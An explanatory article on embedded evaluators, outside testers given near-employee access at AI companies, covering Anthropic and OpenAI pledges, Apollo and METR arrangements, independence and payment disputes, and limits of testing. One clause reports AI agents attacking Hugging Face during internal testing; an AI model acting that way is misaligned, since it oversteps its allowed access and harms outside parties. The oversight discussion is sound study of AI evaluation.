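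**Embedded evaluators** are outsiders who work inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having them in September 2026, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model misses dangers that arise earlier, such as the agents' attack on Hugging Face during internal testing in July. Apollo had a stake in the idea, since it was already taking steps to become an embedded evaluator when it published the paper.

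Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive this access and would publish its risk assessments. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including Apollo and METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged.

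The companies have not settled who should pay the evaluators, whose work could also expose company secrets. The main objection is that evaluators may not be independent. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

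Outside evaluators' access can also depend on whether staff feel free to talk to them. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, two of whom believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on sensitive information.

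Even independent evaluators with full access would be limited in what they could learn from their tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to ensure test results reveal much beyond the settings tested. The evaluators also can't refuse approval, as a drug regulator can. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that their work may achieve little if companies give their findings little weight in decisions. A small team can't check thousands of agent-run experiments either, so it would probably do most good by examining the few safety results on which a release depends and asking whether they share a flaw.
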